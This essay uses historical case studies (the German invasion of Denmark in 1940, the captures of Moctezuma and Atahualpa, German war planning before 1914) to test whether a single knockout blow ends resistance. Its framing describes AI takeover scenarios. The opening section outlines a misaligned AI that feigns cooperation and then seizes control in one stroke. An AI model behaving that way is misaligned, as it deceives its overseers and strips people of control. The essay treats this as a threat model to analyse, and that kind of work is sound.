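# How often has one blow ended resistance? Surprise attacks, decapitation strikes and coups in history, and what they suggest about an attack by AI

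## What counts as a knockout blow, and how to judge whether it worked

A knockout blow is a single operation or short campaign meant to decide a conflict before the victim can recover. Governments, armies and conspirators have tried to do this by attacking without warning, killing or seizing rulers, overrunning a country in a few weeks, or taking over a state from the inside. The question in each case is whether resistance would end if the attacker struck suddenly and everything went to plan.

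Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask this question because some accounts of an AI catastrophe depend on the answer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys what experts have written about losing control of very capable AI systems. The scenarios range from a sudden takeover, in which a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of its builders) acts cooperatively for a time and then seizes control in one stroke, to a gradual one, in which people hand over control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social life. Some writers expect an open contest that takes time. The sudden version assumes that resistance ends once the strike succeeds, and military and political history can test that assumption, at least for human attackers.

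### Four kinds of blow

A surprise first strike is an opening attack on a victim that does not expect it at that time, in that place or in that form. Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is the usual example. A strike can count as a surprise even if the victim had warnings, because a government may think war likely and still misjudge the hour or the method.

Decapitation means killing, capturing or cutting off an opponent's leaders in the hope that its organisation will stop working, as when Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Each case has to be checked to see whether the organisation did stop working.

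A rapid campaign is a larger undertaking that the attacker plans to finish in days or weeks, as Israel did against Egypt, Jordan and Syria in June 1967. The U.S. Army's manual of military terms defines a campaign as a series of related major operations in pursuit of strategic and operational objectives within a given time and space. Plans for rapid campaigns usually follow a strategy of annihilation, which seeks to destroy the enemy's armed force in one or a few decisive battles, rather than a strategy of exhaustion, which wears the enemy down over time. Because a campaign consists of several operations, the attacker has to keep winning, and the defender has some chance to react between them.

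A coup is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the sitting ruler. Chile's armed forces carried one out against President Salvador Allende in September 1973. The definition follows *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which compared 14 earlier studies and found that they disagreed about who could carry out a coup and by what means. Powell and Thyne require that the perpetrators come from within the state. By that rule, the overthrow of the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 was a coup because Iranians carried it out, even though they probably would not have done so without the CIA. The fall of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979 was not a coup, because the Tanzanian army drove him out. The definition also excludes assassinations by outsiders and rebel offensives that no part of the government joins.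 It sets no minimum number of deaths, and most coup attempts are bloodless.

Coup-makers must, by definition, come from inside the state, and this also affects what happens after the blow. A general who arrests the president may already command troops, and the ministries and police forces he did not attack are still working the next morning. A foreign army has to persuade or force soldiers, officials and police to obey it.

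The kinds overlap in practice. An attacker can open a rapid campaign with a surprise first strike and send a battalion after the enemy's leaders the same morning.

### From a hit to a lasting victory

People use the word "success" for several different results. An attacker may only destroy or capture the target. It may go further and end organised resistance, meaning fighting under a command that can give orders, supply its fighters and replace its losses. In a lasting total victory, resistance ends and the victor's control or terms still hold ten years later.

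Organised resistance requires a force with a command, so strikes, illegal newspapers and a lone act of sabotage count only as opposition, even if they cause an occupier serious trouble. An army's surrender ends one organised resistance, but another can form later if irregular groups begin an insurgency (armed resistance after, or without, a regular army in the field) and find leaders, weapons and recruits. Judging whether a blow ended resistance therefore requires checking what happened after the army surrendered.

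After the fighting ends, the victor has to establish its rule if the victory is to last. This stage, called consolidation, requires garrisons, local allies and an administration, and the victor has to defeat any revolts. It takes much longer than the blow itself, and much of the work is done by people who had no part in the attack, including some from the defeated side.

How long a result must hold before it counts is a matter of convention. Powell and Thyne treat a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days, and Powell still uses this rule in the version of the data he updates. The Soviet hardliners who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed by that test. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the plotters had installed a government of their own choosing, but decided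 against it because outsiders can rarely establish what plotters wanted. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005, for instance, held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

Seven days is a sensible test of whether plotters seized the state but a poor test of whether they kept it, because a junta that fell after two weeks would pass. Ten years is arbitrary too, but it allows time for an insurgency to grow, an occupier to tire of the losses and expense, and outside powers to intervene.

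### Four questions to put to every case

- Did the blow hit what the attacker aimed at?
- Did organised resistance stop, and how soon?
- Who had the authority to stop it?
- Did the result still hold ten years later?

Whether a blow hit its target depends on what the attacker planned to hit. For example, a raid that sinks ten ships has missed its target if the planners were aiming for the harbour.

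Authority matters because a surrender is an order, and it has to come from someone the fighters recognise as entitled to give it. An attacker who kills everyone with that right may leave nobody who can call off the fighting. If a government survives and can still reach its troops, the attacker has someone to bargain with, though that government may refuse.

### Denmark, 9 April 1940

The German invasion of Denmark is a small-scale example of how to apply these questions. Historians agree on the main events, though Danes have argued ever since about whether their government should have fought.

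Germany wanted Denmark chiefly as a way to Norway, which it attacked on the same day. From the airfields at Aalborg, in northern Jutland, German aircraft could carry troops and fuel to Norway. Denmark was neutral, had signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in 1939, and had very small forces. *Danish Reactions to German Occupation* (Holbraad 2017) gives a standing army of 6,263 men in early February 1940, with about 8,000 more recruits by the end of March, and describes Copenhagen as practically without air defence. The Danish foreign ministry had known since mid-January that Germany and Britain might both be preparing to act against Denmark and Norway, but the reports did little to change the country's defences. *Conspiracy, Guilt and Rationality*, a study of how Danes have remembered the day, still classes the invasion as a surprise attack, and by the definition above it was one. The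 government had some warning, but it had not let the army take up defensive positions, for fear of provoking Germany.

German troops crossed the land border at 04:15 and landed from ships at several ports, including Copenhagen. Paratroops took the Aalborg airfield without a fight, and German aircraft made more than 200 landings and take-offs there that day. In the capital, a battalion captured the Citadel, the army's headquarters, without firing a shot. It then marched on the royal palace, where the Royal Guard stopped it. The Germans had what they needed for the Norwegian campaign, but they had not captured the king.

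The Danish government decided at 06:00 to end the fighting, after German bombers had flown over Copenhagen. Bunkermuseum Hanstholm puts the dead at 16 Danes and two or three Germans. In the town of Haderslev, soldiers at a roadblock stopped shooting when they got a telephone call from Copenhagen, but the garrison in the barracks kept firing until its own order arrived at 08:15. One regimental commander believed the Germans had forced the order on the government, and took his unit to Sweden. Organised resistance still ended within hours, making this one of the shortest campaigns of the war.

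King Christian X and his ministers had the authority to stop the fighting, and they conferred while the Guard was still holding the streets around the palace. General William Prior, the commander-in-chief, wanted to fight on, but the others overruled him. According to the National Museum of Denmark's *German occupation (1940-1945)*, the government thought the Germans were too strong to justify further resistance and feared heavy bombing of Danish towns. Holbraad records that Germany also offered terms, promising to respect Denmark's territory and political sovereignty and not to use the country as a base against its enemies. The Danish government accepted "under protest", as quoted in Aarhus University's *The occupation, 1940–1945*, and went on governing through its own parliament, courts and civil service.

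The fighting in Denmark ended because a government that was still free, and whose army still obeyed it, chose to accept an offer. In Norway the king and government escaped, eventually reaching London, and the regular forces there fought until 10 June. Norway also had mountains and the help of Allied troops, so we can't tell from this contrast how much the escape of its leaders mattered. But the same attacker, striking both countries on the same morning, got a surrender in one and two months of war in the other.

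The arrangement in Denmark held for about three years and required little effort from Germany, because Danish officials did most of the work of consolidating control. The policy was also popular. According to Aarhus University, the parties of the national unity government won over 93 per cent of the vote in the parliamentary election of April 1943, while the Danish Nazi party never won more than 2.1 per cent during the occupation.

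But sabotage groups had begun to form in 1942, and in the summer of 1943, after German defeats in Russia and North Africa, strikes and street fights spread from town to town. On 28 August Germany demanded a ban on strikes and the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused, and German forces disarmed the Danish army in a surprise attack that night. The navy resisted long enough to sink 30 of its own vessels, according to the Royal Danish Library's *The August Uprising 1943*, and 13 more escaped to Sweden. The government resigned the next day.

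In September the main underground organisations set up a Freedom Council to coordinate their work. Britain's Special Operations Executive, which supported resistance groups in occupied Europe, sent organisers, radio operators, weapons and explosives. By June 1944 the council had a command committee for an underground army. Organised resistance had returned three to four years after the order of 9 April 1940 ended it.

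It did not drive the Germans out. As Aarhus University notes, the decisive battles of the last weeks took place elsewhere in Europe, and Danes learned of their liberation from the radio on the evening of 4 May 1945. By April 1950, ten years after the invasion, Denmark had governed itself for almost five years, so the German victory does not count as lasting. With a limit of five years it would have counted, because the occupation ended less than a month after the fifth anniversary of the invasion.

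Germany lost Denmark because it lost a larger war, against powers that the attack of 9 April had not hit. Those powers also armed the Danish resistance, and Holbraad lists news of German defeats as one reason more Danes joined it. An attacker with no undefeated enemies elsewhere might have kept Denmark for decades. The case is good evidence that a blow can end regular fighting in a morning, but weak evidence about how long a beaten country goes without resisting when nobody outside can help it.

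### Why the famous cases are not a random sample

Attackers choose their moment and their victim, as Germany did with Denmark, and a state that expects to fail usually doesn't attack. Because of this selection effect, recorded strikes differ from the strikes that might have been tried. People also remember the spectacular successes and disasters and forget the rest, which distorts the sample further.

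Even careful lists of coups leave out some attempts. Powell and Thyne found that several earlier datasets contained only successful coups, which makes it impossible to learn from them why coups fail. A narrow definition can also exclude failed attempts. Civilians in government often begin a coup, and the military then decides whether it succeeds. If Powell and Thyne had counted only coups by soldiers, they would have missed attempts such as that of Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, in 1962, which failed because he could not win enough support in the army. They left out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. That choice is reasonable, but it means their count omits real conspiracies that the police broke up the night before.

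The cases can show, step by step, how a blow led to the end of resistance or failed to, but not how often a blow does end it. That takes statistical studies of many wars, coups and removals of leaders. These studies, which come after the cases, have selection problems of their own.

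## The Spanish capture of Moctezuma and Atahualpa, and the resistance that followed

Twice in the sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards or fewer took an emperor prisoner inside his own empire. Hernán Cortés captured Moctezuma, ruler of the Mexica (the people of Tenochtitlan, now usually called the Aztecs), sometime between November 1519 and June 1520. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa on 16 November 1532, with 168 men. These are the most famous cases of decapitation by a very small force, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used them as precedents for a takeover by AI. In both empires the heaviest fighting came after the capture, and the Spaniards needed native allies to win it.

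Most of the early evidence comes from the winners. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, notes that Cortés's letters to King Charles V are the only documents known for certain to have been written by a participant during the conquest of Mexico, and that no native accounts survive from the 1520s or 1530s. Cortés also had a strong motive to exaggerate, because he had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission, which legally made him a traitor, and he needed the king's pardon. Historians therefore disagree about how and when he captured Moctezuma. The capture of Atahualpa is much less controversial.

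### Cortés in Tenochtitlan

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in 1519, scuttled his ships so that his men could not turn back, and marched inland. The people of Tlaxcala, an independent state and old enemy of the Mexica, fought him briefly and then joined him. On 8 November he entered Tenochtitlan with about 500 Spanish infantry and thousands of native allies, according to Molina Villeta (2024), *Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán*. The city stood on an island in a lake, connected to the shore by causeways. Estimates of its population range from 60,000 to 250,000, so its inhabitants outnumbered the Spaniards by at least a hundred to one.

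Townsend argues that Moctezuma let the Spaniards in because he had good reports of their march and knew that they won battles in the open. Heavy losses just outside his capital would have encouraged the subject towns to revolt, so he could not fight unless he was sure of winning quickly. The older explanation, that he took Cortés for a returning god, has little support in sources from the time.

Cortés told the king that he seized Moctezuma six days after arriving. His pretext was that Qualpopoca, a Mexica noble who collected tribute on the coast, had killed some Spaniards. In his letter, translated in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Decides to Imprison Moctezuma*, he claims to have promised that Moctezuma would remain "in the full possession of his liberty" while living in the Spaniards' quarters. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition who wrote his memoir in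 old age, remembered a rougher scene. In the passage reprinted in the Association's *Spaniards Put Moctezuma under House Arrest*, Cortés warns Moctezuma that the captains will kill him at once if he cries out, and Moctezuma replies that nobody can give such an order to a man like him. After several hours of talk he went with them. Two weeks later Cortés burned Qualpopoca and 15 others in the public square, and kept Moctezuma in irons for that day.

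According to Spanish accounts, Moctezuma kept his servants and went on governing over the following months. He visited temples, went on excursions and gave the Spaniards gold. Cortés "essentially ruled through Moctezuma", as Fitch (2004) puts it in *The Narvaez Expedition*. The Mexica did not rise against the Spaniards at once. Macmillan's *The Massacre of the Nobles*, a textbook extract, suggests that the nobles may have feared for their ruler's life or been too divided to act together. But his authority was shrinking. According to PBS's *The Fall of the Aztecs*, the Mexica increasingly resented the Spaniards' attacks on their religion and their demands for gold.

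In April 1520 the governor of Cuba sent more than a thousand soldiers under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. *El castillo de naipes de Hernán Cortés se derrumba* (Navarrete Linares 2020) recounts that Moctezuma's messengers brought Cortés the news, and that Narváez publicly called Cortés and his men traitors and said he meant to execute them. The Mexica could now see that the Spaniards were divided. Cortés left Pedro de Alvarado in charge of the city and marched to the coast, planning to seize Narváez in his quarters at night. He expected no further trouble from Narváez's men once he had captured their commander, according to a letter in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Defeats Narvaez*.

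Cortés was right. Narváez's soldiers came over to him, and he returned with a much larger force. This second decapitation succeeded completely, probably because Narváez's men had little reason to fight on. They had come to get rich, and Cortés, a fellow Spaniard, offered them a share. The Mexica had more reason to resist because they stood to lose their city and their gods.

While Cortés was away, Alvarado's men attacked unarmed nobles and warriors during a religious festival in May 1520, and the city revolted. Cortés returned to find the market closed, as Díaz describes in a passage reprinted in Fitch (2004), *The Death of Moctezuma*. Moctezuma appealed to the crowd from a rooftop to stop fighting, but the fighting continued. He died on about 29 June. Most Spanish writers blamed a stone from the crowd, while several later native writers accused the Spaniards of stabbing or strangling him.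 Molina Villeta doubts that the Spaniards killed him, because he was Cortés's only ally in the city. Almost nobody saw him die, and the question will probably stay open.

On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fled along a causeway. Townsend estimates losses of 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans, and other estimates are higher.

### The dispute over the date of the arrest

Several historians reject Cortés's account, in which he governed through the captive Moctezuma for six months. In a 1995 article that both Townsend and Molina Villeta discuss, Francis Brooks pointed out that Cortés supposedly controlled the empire from November 1519 but told nobody outside it until 1520, although he had shipbuilders who could have built a vessel to carry the news. Cortés also describes Moctezuma as a prisoner in one passage and as a ruler at liberty in the next. Brooks accepted that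 Cortés arrested Moctezuma, but dated the arrest to April 1520, when Narváez landed.

Townsend agrees. The friar Diego Durán, who used native informants, wrote that Moctezuma was confined for 80 days, and counting back from his death gives about 10 April. In the Annals of Tlatelolco, the earliest known native record, the Spaniards detain Moctezuma only after Cortés learns that he must leave for the coast. Townsend also gives a legal motive for dating the capture earlier. Charles V could annex only lands that came to him voluntarily or through a just war, so Cortés needed Moctezuma to have submitted before the Mexica rose, which would make their rising treason and the war against it just.

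Matthew Restall (2020) goes further, writing that Cortés did not put Moctezuma in chains until May 1520, when open war began, or perhaps June. In his 2018 book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall rejects the story of a surrender altogether. As Cañizares-Esguerra summarises it in a review, Moctezuma steered the Spaniards to his capital and kept them near his zoo and gardens as curiosities that added to his prestige. Eakin (2018), in another review, notes that even in Restall's version, letting Cortés into the city was a huge miscalculation that cost Moctezuma his life and his empire.

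The book has severe critics. Grunberg (2022), reviewing the Spanish edition, objects that many archival statements by witnesses contradict Restall's denial that Cortés imprisoned Moctezuma, and that Restall lists no sources for the denial. Grunberg also corrects many of Restall's numbers. Molina Villeta criticises Restall for replacing one simple story with another. He proposes that Cortés and Moctezuma made a pact, which Cortés presented as a surrender and Moctezuma saw as a necessary alliance. He relies partly on petitions by Moctezuma's descendants, who wrote that Moctezuma moved house of his own free will and did not mention an arrest. The petitions are weaker evidence than Molina Villeta allows, because the descendants were asking the Spanish crown for pensions as a reward for Moctezuma's services, and their claim was stronger if he had given up his empire freely.

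The April date seems the most likely. It explains Cortés's silence and is compatible with the sworn testimony that Spanish soldiers guarded Moctezuma day and night, which Townsend places in that spring. It would also mean that the seizure kept the Mexica quiet for a few weeks, until the city rose in May, and that the calm of the previous winter came from Moctezuma's own policy of receiving the Spaniards as guests.

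### The siege and fall of Tenochtitlan

The Mexica quickly replaced Moctezuma with his brother Cuitláhuac. According to Spanish accounts, Cortés had freed Cuitláhuac during the rising to get the market reopened. Cuitláhuac led the fighting instead.

Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala, where the lords could have finished him off but kept the alliance. Within days the Spaniards were attacking villages that sided with the Mexica. Seven ships carrying men and supplies reached the coast in mid-1520, and three more came early in 1521. Smallpox had arrived with Narváez's fleet, according to Omniatlas's *North America 1520*. It killed Maxixcatl, a lord of Tlaxcala who had backed the Spanish alliance, and Cuitláhuac, who had been in power for about 80 days. Cuauhtémoc, a younger relative of Cuitláhuac, took over and prepared to defend the city.

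On 28 April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, about 700 foot soldiers with swords and 18 cannon. His small warships on the lake cut the city off from food and sank its canoes. Estimates of the number of his native allies range from 50,000 to 200,000, so even by the lowest estimate fewer than one in 50 of the besiegers were Spanish.

The siege lasted from late May to mid-August. At the end of June the Mexica ambushed an assault, captured at least 40 Spaniards and sacrificed them, and many of Cortés's allies went home. The usual explanation for their return is that the Mexica priests' promise of victory within eight days had failed. Townsend prefers a practical explanation, the arrival of another ship with powder and crossbows, which Cortés reports directly before the allies' return.

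On 13 August 1521 a Spanish captain, Garci Holguín, overtook a canoe and captured Cuauhtémoc, and the fighting ended that day (scene reprinted in Fitch 2004, *Cuauhtemoc Is Taken Prisoner*). Capturing a ruler had not brought peace in 1520, but it did in 1521, after 11 weeks of siege, hunger and disease had destroyed most of the means to resist.

By the four questions from the previous section, the seizure of Moctezuma hit its target but did not stop organised resistance, which began within weeks or months and went on for more than a year. Moctezuma had the authority to order his people to stop fighting, and did so, but they no longer obeyed him, whereas Cuauhtémoc had that authority and was obeyed. Spanish rule in central Mexico still held ten years after August 1521 and lasted nearly three centuries, so the campaign of 1520–21 counts as a lasting total victory, although Cortés's original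 plan to rule through a captive had failed.

### The ambush at Cajamarca

Pizarro came to Peru at the end of a civil war. The Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir had died in about 1527, in an epidemic that many historians identify as smallpox, and two of his other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, fought over who would succeed him. In 1532 Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar near the capital, Cusco. Atahualpa was resting with an army of tens of thousands outside the northern town of Cajamarca when Pizarro arrived on 15 November with 62 horsemen, 106 foot soldiers, four small cannon and about a dozen handguns.

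Pizarro invited Atahualpa to meet in the town square the next day and hid his men in the buildings around it. Atahualpa came on a litter with several thousand attendants, nearly all unarmed. A friar, Vicente de Valverde, explained the Christian faith through an interpreter and showed him a religious book, which Atahualpa threw to the ground. The Spaniards fired their guns and charged on horseback. The attendants kept holding up the litter as the Spaniards cut them down, until Pizarro pulled Atahualpa off it. Two or three thousand people had died by nightfall. Pizarro was wounded, but no Spaniard died. Atahualpa's army outside the town did not attack, and most of it dispersed.

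Atahualpa offered to fill a room once with gold and twice with silver in exchange for his freedom. For the next eight months his orders brought treasure from all over the empire. A few Spaniards travelled safely to Cusco to strip the main temple, though Atahualpa's general Quizquiz held the city. Pizarro's brother Hernando persuaded another general, Chalcuchima, to come to Cajamarca, where the Spaniards held him too. While captive, Atahualpa also had his rival Huáscar killed to win their civil war.

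In April 1533 Diego de Almagro arrived with about 150 more Spaniards. The Spaniards melted down about six tonnes of gold and nearly twelve of silver. Then a rumour spread that an Inca army was coming to free Atahualpa, and Pizarro sent Hernando de Soto to look for it. The Spaniards tried Atahualpa and strangled him on 26 July (older accounts give 29 August), before de Soto returned to report that no such army existed.

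As a hostage, Atahualpa could order his armies to attack as well as to wait. Once the Spaniards had the ransom, they had less to gain from keeping him alive and just as much to fear from him.

### Puppet rulers and Manco Inca's war

Killing Atahualpa freed his generals to fight. Pizarro crowned Túpac Huallpa, another son of Huayna Capac, who died within a few months. On the road to Cusco, Pizarro met Manco, a prince who had survived the massacre of Huáscar's relatives, and made him the next Inca. Many people in Cusco saw Atahualpa's soldiers as an occupying army, and Manco had good reason to treat the Spaniards as allies against them. The Spaniards and their native allies beat Quizquiz, one of Atahualpa's generals, outside the city and entered it in November 1533, a year after the ambush. Quizquiz retreated north, where his own officers killed him in 1534. Rumiñahui, another of the generals,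 held out around Quito until the Spaniards captured and executed him in 1535.

Manco ruled as Pizarro's partner for just over two years. In that time Pizarro's brothers demanded ever more gold from him, chained him up and took his wife. In April 1536 he left Cusco on the pretext of fetching a golden statue, and he raised the largest army the Spaniards faced in Peru. On 6 May it attacked the city, setting fire to the thatched roofs. Spanish writers put the army's size at 100,000 men or more, which is probably too high. About 190 Spaniards and a larger number of native allies were inside the city.

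The defenders of Cuzco retook the fortress of Sacsayhuamán above the city, though Juan Pizarro died in the assault. Elsewhere, Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui trapped several relief columns in mountain gorges, where horses were useless, and rolled boulders onto them, killing hundreds of Spaniards. He then attacked Lima, the Spaniards' new capital on the coast, where cavalry killed him on open ground. Francisco Pizarro asked Spanish governors around the Caribbean and in Mexico for help, which came by ship. Many of Manco's soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant their fields. The siege lasted ten months, and the return of Almagro's expedition from Chile in 1537 ended Manco's chance of taking the city.

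Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of steep forested mountains north-west of Cusco, where he and his sons kept an Inca state going. The Spaniards were too busy fighting each other to destroy it. Pizarro's party executed Almagro in 1538, Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in 1541, and Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a rebellion against the crown that lasted until 1548. Manco sheltered some of Pizarro's killers, who murdered Manco too in about 1544. His son Sayri Túpac accepted an estate from the viceroy and left Vilcabamba in 1557. Another son, Titu Cusi, negotiated with the Spaniards but stayed in Vilcabamba. In 1572 a Spanish expedition captured a third son, Túpac Amaru, and the viceroy had him beheaded in Cusco, almost 40 years after the ambush at Cajamarca.

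Pizarro captured Atahualpa at Cajamarca, as he had intended. This stopped most organised resistance for eight months, because Atahualpa had the authority to hold his generals back and used it. Once he was dead, nobody had that authority over the whole empire, and the Spaniards had to defeat the generals, and later Manco, one after another. Ten years after the ambush, in November 1542, Spaniards ruled Cusco, Lima and Quito, but Manco was still at large with a small state. By the strict definition that is not a lasting total victory, since resistance had not ended. But no Inca army seriously threatened Spanish control of most of the empire again in the sixteenth century.

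### Why a captive ruler gave control for months but not for good

The Aztec and Inca empires both depended on one man's orders to call out armies and collect tribute. The Nahuatl word for a ruler, *tlatoani*, means "he who speaks". Capturing the ruler let the attackers use an organisation they could never have built themselves. Pizarro did not have to search for Peru's gold, because Atahualpa ordered porters who had never seen a Spaniard to bring it to him.

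Fear for the hostage also restrained his subjects. Atahualpa's generals probably expected that an attack on Cajamarca would kill him. Waiting also seemed to carry little risk while they thought the Spaniards might take the gold and go home. Townsend suggests that Moctezuma hoped for the same thing.

Each of these advantages weakened as the Spanish used it. A captive who keeps ordering his people to hand over treasure to foreigners begins to look like the foreigners' servant. In the Florentine Codex, which native students and the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled decades later, Moctezuma keeps giving orders after the massacre at the festival, but the nobles no longer obey. The Mexica could also replace him. A council chose each new ruler from the royal family, so they could install Cuitláhuac without waiting for a son to inherit. The Inca succession was more open to dispute, which had caused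 the civil war and now gave Pizarro several princes to choose from.

The captors also made enemies of people who had been cooperating, or at least waiting, through Alvarado's massacre, the execution of Atahualpa and the Pizarro brothers' treatment of Manco. Orders from a captive ruler weren't enough to make people tolerate the occupation. If Alvarado had kept his men in their quarters, the Mexica might have stayed quiet for longer, though Narváez's landing had already made trouble likely.

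### What ended large-scale resistance

The Spaniards relied on native allies to overcome this resistance. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls the story that Cortés and 500 Spaniards toppled the empire a falsehood that leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican warriors, guides and translators. The allies carried supplies, filled in canals and did most of the fighting and dying. The siege nearly stalled when they left after the Spanish defeat of June 1521, and it succeeded after they returned. In Peru, the Cañari, the Chachapoya and other peoples conquered by the Incas fought for the Spaniards, as did some Inca nobles.

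Historians disagree about whether the Spaniards were using their native allies or the allies were using them. In Restall's account, as Cañizares-Esguerra reports it, Tlaxcalan lords chose the route to Tenochtitlan and planned the massacre of Cholula's nobles on the way, and the final siege was a war between alliances of Nahua cities. Grunberg replies that no source describes the war as a clash of two native alliances. He credits Cortés with seeing that the empire was close to revolt and making himself head of the coalition. Both may be partly right, since the Tlaxcalans had their own aims but the Spaniards ended up ruling.

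Townsend gives the best argument for the importance of weapons. Steel armour stopped most arrows, while crossbow bolts and bullets went through cotton armour at long range. Three horses could turn a losing fight into a rout of the enemy. In the campaign of 1521, Cortés fought for weeks before the first Spaniard died. In her view, this technological lead also explains the alliances. Towns joined the Spaniards because they had seen what happened to towns that didn't, and because Spanish ships kept coming. Cortés wrote that the Tlaxcalans made peace to save their houses and families, after he had burned more than ten of their villages.

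She also claims that some Spanish expedition was bound to conquer the Mexica, which is harder to accept. Spaniards with the same steel, horses and guns suffered heavy losses on the causeway in June 1520, in the Andean gorges in 1536 and in Florida, where Narváez landed in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four came back. With better weapons, the Spaniards won on open ground but often lost in streets, forests and mountains. It is more plausible that their lead in weapons made defeat unlikely to be final, since they could lose one expedition and send another.

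That depended on reinforcements. Grunberg counts almost 600 men who left Cuba with Cortés and about 2,100 conquistadors who had landed in Mexico by August 1521, so most came on other expeditions. The Mexica and the Incas could kill Spaniards, but they could not reach the ports and shipyards that sent more. In Mexico and Peru only the attackers had powerful friends overseas, whereas in Denmark in 1940 the beaten side had them.

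Smallpox probably did more to help the Spanish consolidate their rule than to win battles. It struck Tlaxcala as well as Tenochtitlan, so, as Townsend notes, it can be argued that disease did not decide the war. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, an effective Mexica commander, but Cuauhtémoc defended the city for months afterwards. Grunberg and Restall, who disagree about most things, agree that smallpox was important. Over the following decades, epidemics killed so many people that later revolts had fewer fighters to draw on. In Peru, the earlier epidemic did its greatest damage by killing the emperor and his heir, if disease did kill them.

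The civil war that followed gave Pizarro his chance. It kept Atahualpa near Cajamarca, made half the empire glad to see him captured, and brought Manco to the Spanish side. Without it, Pizarro's 168 men would have had to march through a united empire with time to study them.

After the sieges, the Spaniards kept control by confirming cooperative lords in office and collecting tribute through them. Paullu, Manco's half-brother, fought on the Spanish side, took the title of Inca in 1537 and lived in Cusco as a wealthy ally until he died in 1549. A rival Inca in the capital made it much harder for Manco to claim that all Incas owed him obedience. Restall argues that the Spanish conquest began rather than ended on 13 August 1521, when Tenochtitlan fell, because Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were then the strongest powers in a fragmented empire. The Spaniards took years to turn these allies into subjects.

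Of these causes, allies and reinforcements seem indispensable in Mexico. In Peru the civil war gave the Spaniards much of the help that Cortés got from the Tlaxcalans, and reinforcements mattered most in 1536–37. Weapons made a small Spanish force worth allying with. Disease weakened all the native peoples and left the Spaniards, most of whom had been exposed to it in childhood, better able to rule. Seizing the rulers gained time for the other causes to take effect, and it gained a lot of time in Peru.

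### How long the conquest took

Most of the Americas remained unconquered after the two capitals fell. In 1540 the Caxcanes and their neighbours in western Mexico began the Mixtón War, fighting from fortified hilltops. Pedro de Alvarado died in the war in 1541, and the viceroy needed tens of thousands of native allies, many from central Mexico, to win it in 1542. From about 1550 the Spaniards fought the Chichimeca War against mobile peoples of the northern plateau, who raided the roads to the silver mines. No emperor ruled these peoples, so the Spaniards could not stop the war by capturing one person. The war lasted about 40 years, until Spanish officials began to buy peace with food, clothing and land.

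The Spanish crown had declared the conquest over before then. Grunberg notes that the crown's 1573 ordinances removed the words "conquest" and "conqueror" from official use, and he takes this as a sign that it now gave priority to settlement.

The Maya, who lived in many separate states, took the longest to conquer. The Spaniards needed about 20 years to gain control of northern Yucatán. The Itza kingdom, in the forests of what is now Guatemala, stayed independent until Spanish troops took its island capital, Nojpetén, by boat on 13 March 1697, almost 176 years after Cuauhtémoc's capture.

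## Plans for a short war that became long ones: Germany in 1914 and Russia in 2022

Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, who improvised far from home with a few hundred men each, modern states have planned knockout blows with general staffs, intelligence services and whole armies. In August 1914 German commanders hoped to defeat France in about six weeks, and in February 2022 Russian leaders hoped to control Kyiv within days. German troops came within about 40 kilometres of Paris, and Russian troops reached the suburbs of Kyiv. Neither army took the capital, and each war went on for more than four years.

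### Battle or exhaustion

The officers who planned the campaign of 1914 had grown up with the ideas of Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general whose unfinished book *On War* appeared in 1832, after his death. Clausewitz had fought against Napoleon, who overthrew states by destroying their armies, and came to think that destroying the enemy's forces was the most effective means in war. Later officers remembered that part best. But Clausewitz also argued, in the book's first chapter, that a war never consists of a single blow. A state cannot use all its strength at once, because it can draw on its territory, population and allies only over time. The result is not final either, because the loser may see defeat as a temporary misfortune that later politics can repair.

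In a note of 10 July 1827, Clausewitz distinguished wars in which the attacker overthrows the enemy and dictates the peace from wars in which he takes some territory and negotiates. The historian Hans Delbrück (1848–1929) built a theory of strategy on this note, as Engelsberg Ideas' *The forgotten lessons of First World War strategy* explains. In his strategy of annihilation, the commander aims only for a decisive battle. In his strategy of exhaustion, the commander moves between battle and manoeuvre, and fights only when it is to his advantage. According to the U.S. Army War College's journal War Room, Delbrück classed Alexander, Caesar and Napoleon as strategists of annihilation, and Pericles, Gustavus Adolphus and Frederick the Great as strategists of exhaustion. The German word for the first kind, *Niederwerfung*, is milder than "annihilation", and the Marine Corps Association's *Annihilation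 vs. Attrition* also translates it as "overthrow".

Delbrück argued that Frederick the Great, whose Prussia faced Austria, France and Russia together in the Seven Years' War (1756–63), wanted his state to survive and did not expect to destroy his enemies. Historians on the General Staff, which planned Germany's wars, objected more and more strongly. They saw Frederick as a forerunner of Napoleon, and they had some evidence, because he had attacked larger armies at Leuthen, Zorndorf and Kunersdorf. They also had professional reasons to object. The Staff taught officers to seek decisive battle, partly by using Frederick's campaigns as examples, and some officers thought a professor unfit to judge generals, although Delbrück had served in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71.

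The quarrel also mattered for the next war. By the 1890s Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, much as Frederick had. If he had survived by outlasting a coalition, planners who wanted to destroy one enemy in a single campaign could no longer cite him as their most respected precedent.

### The march to the Marne

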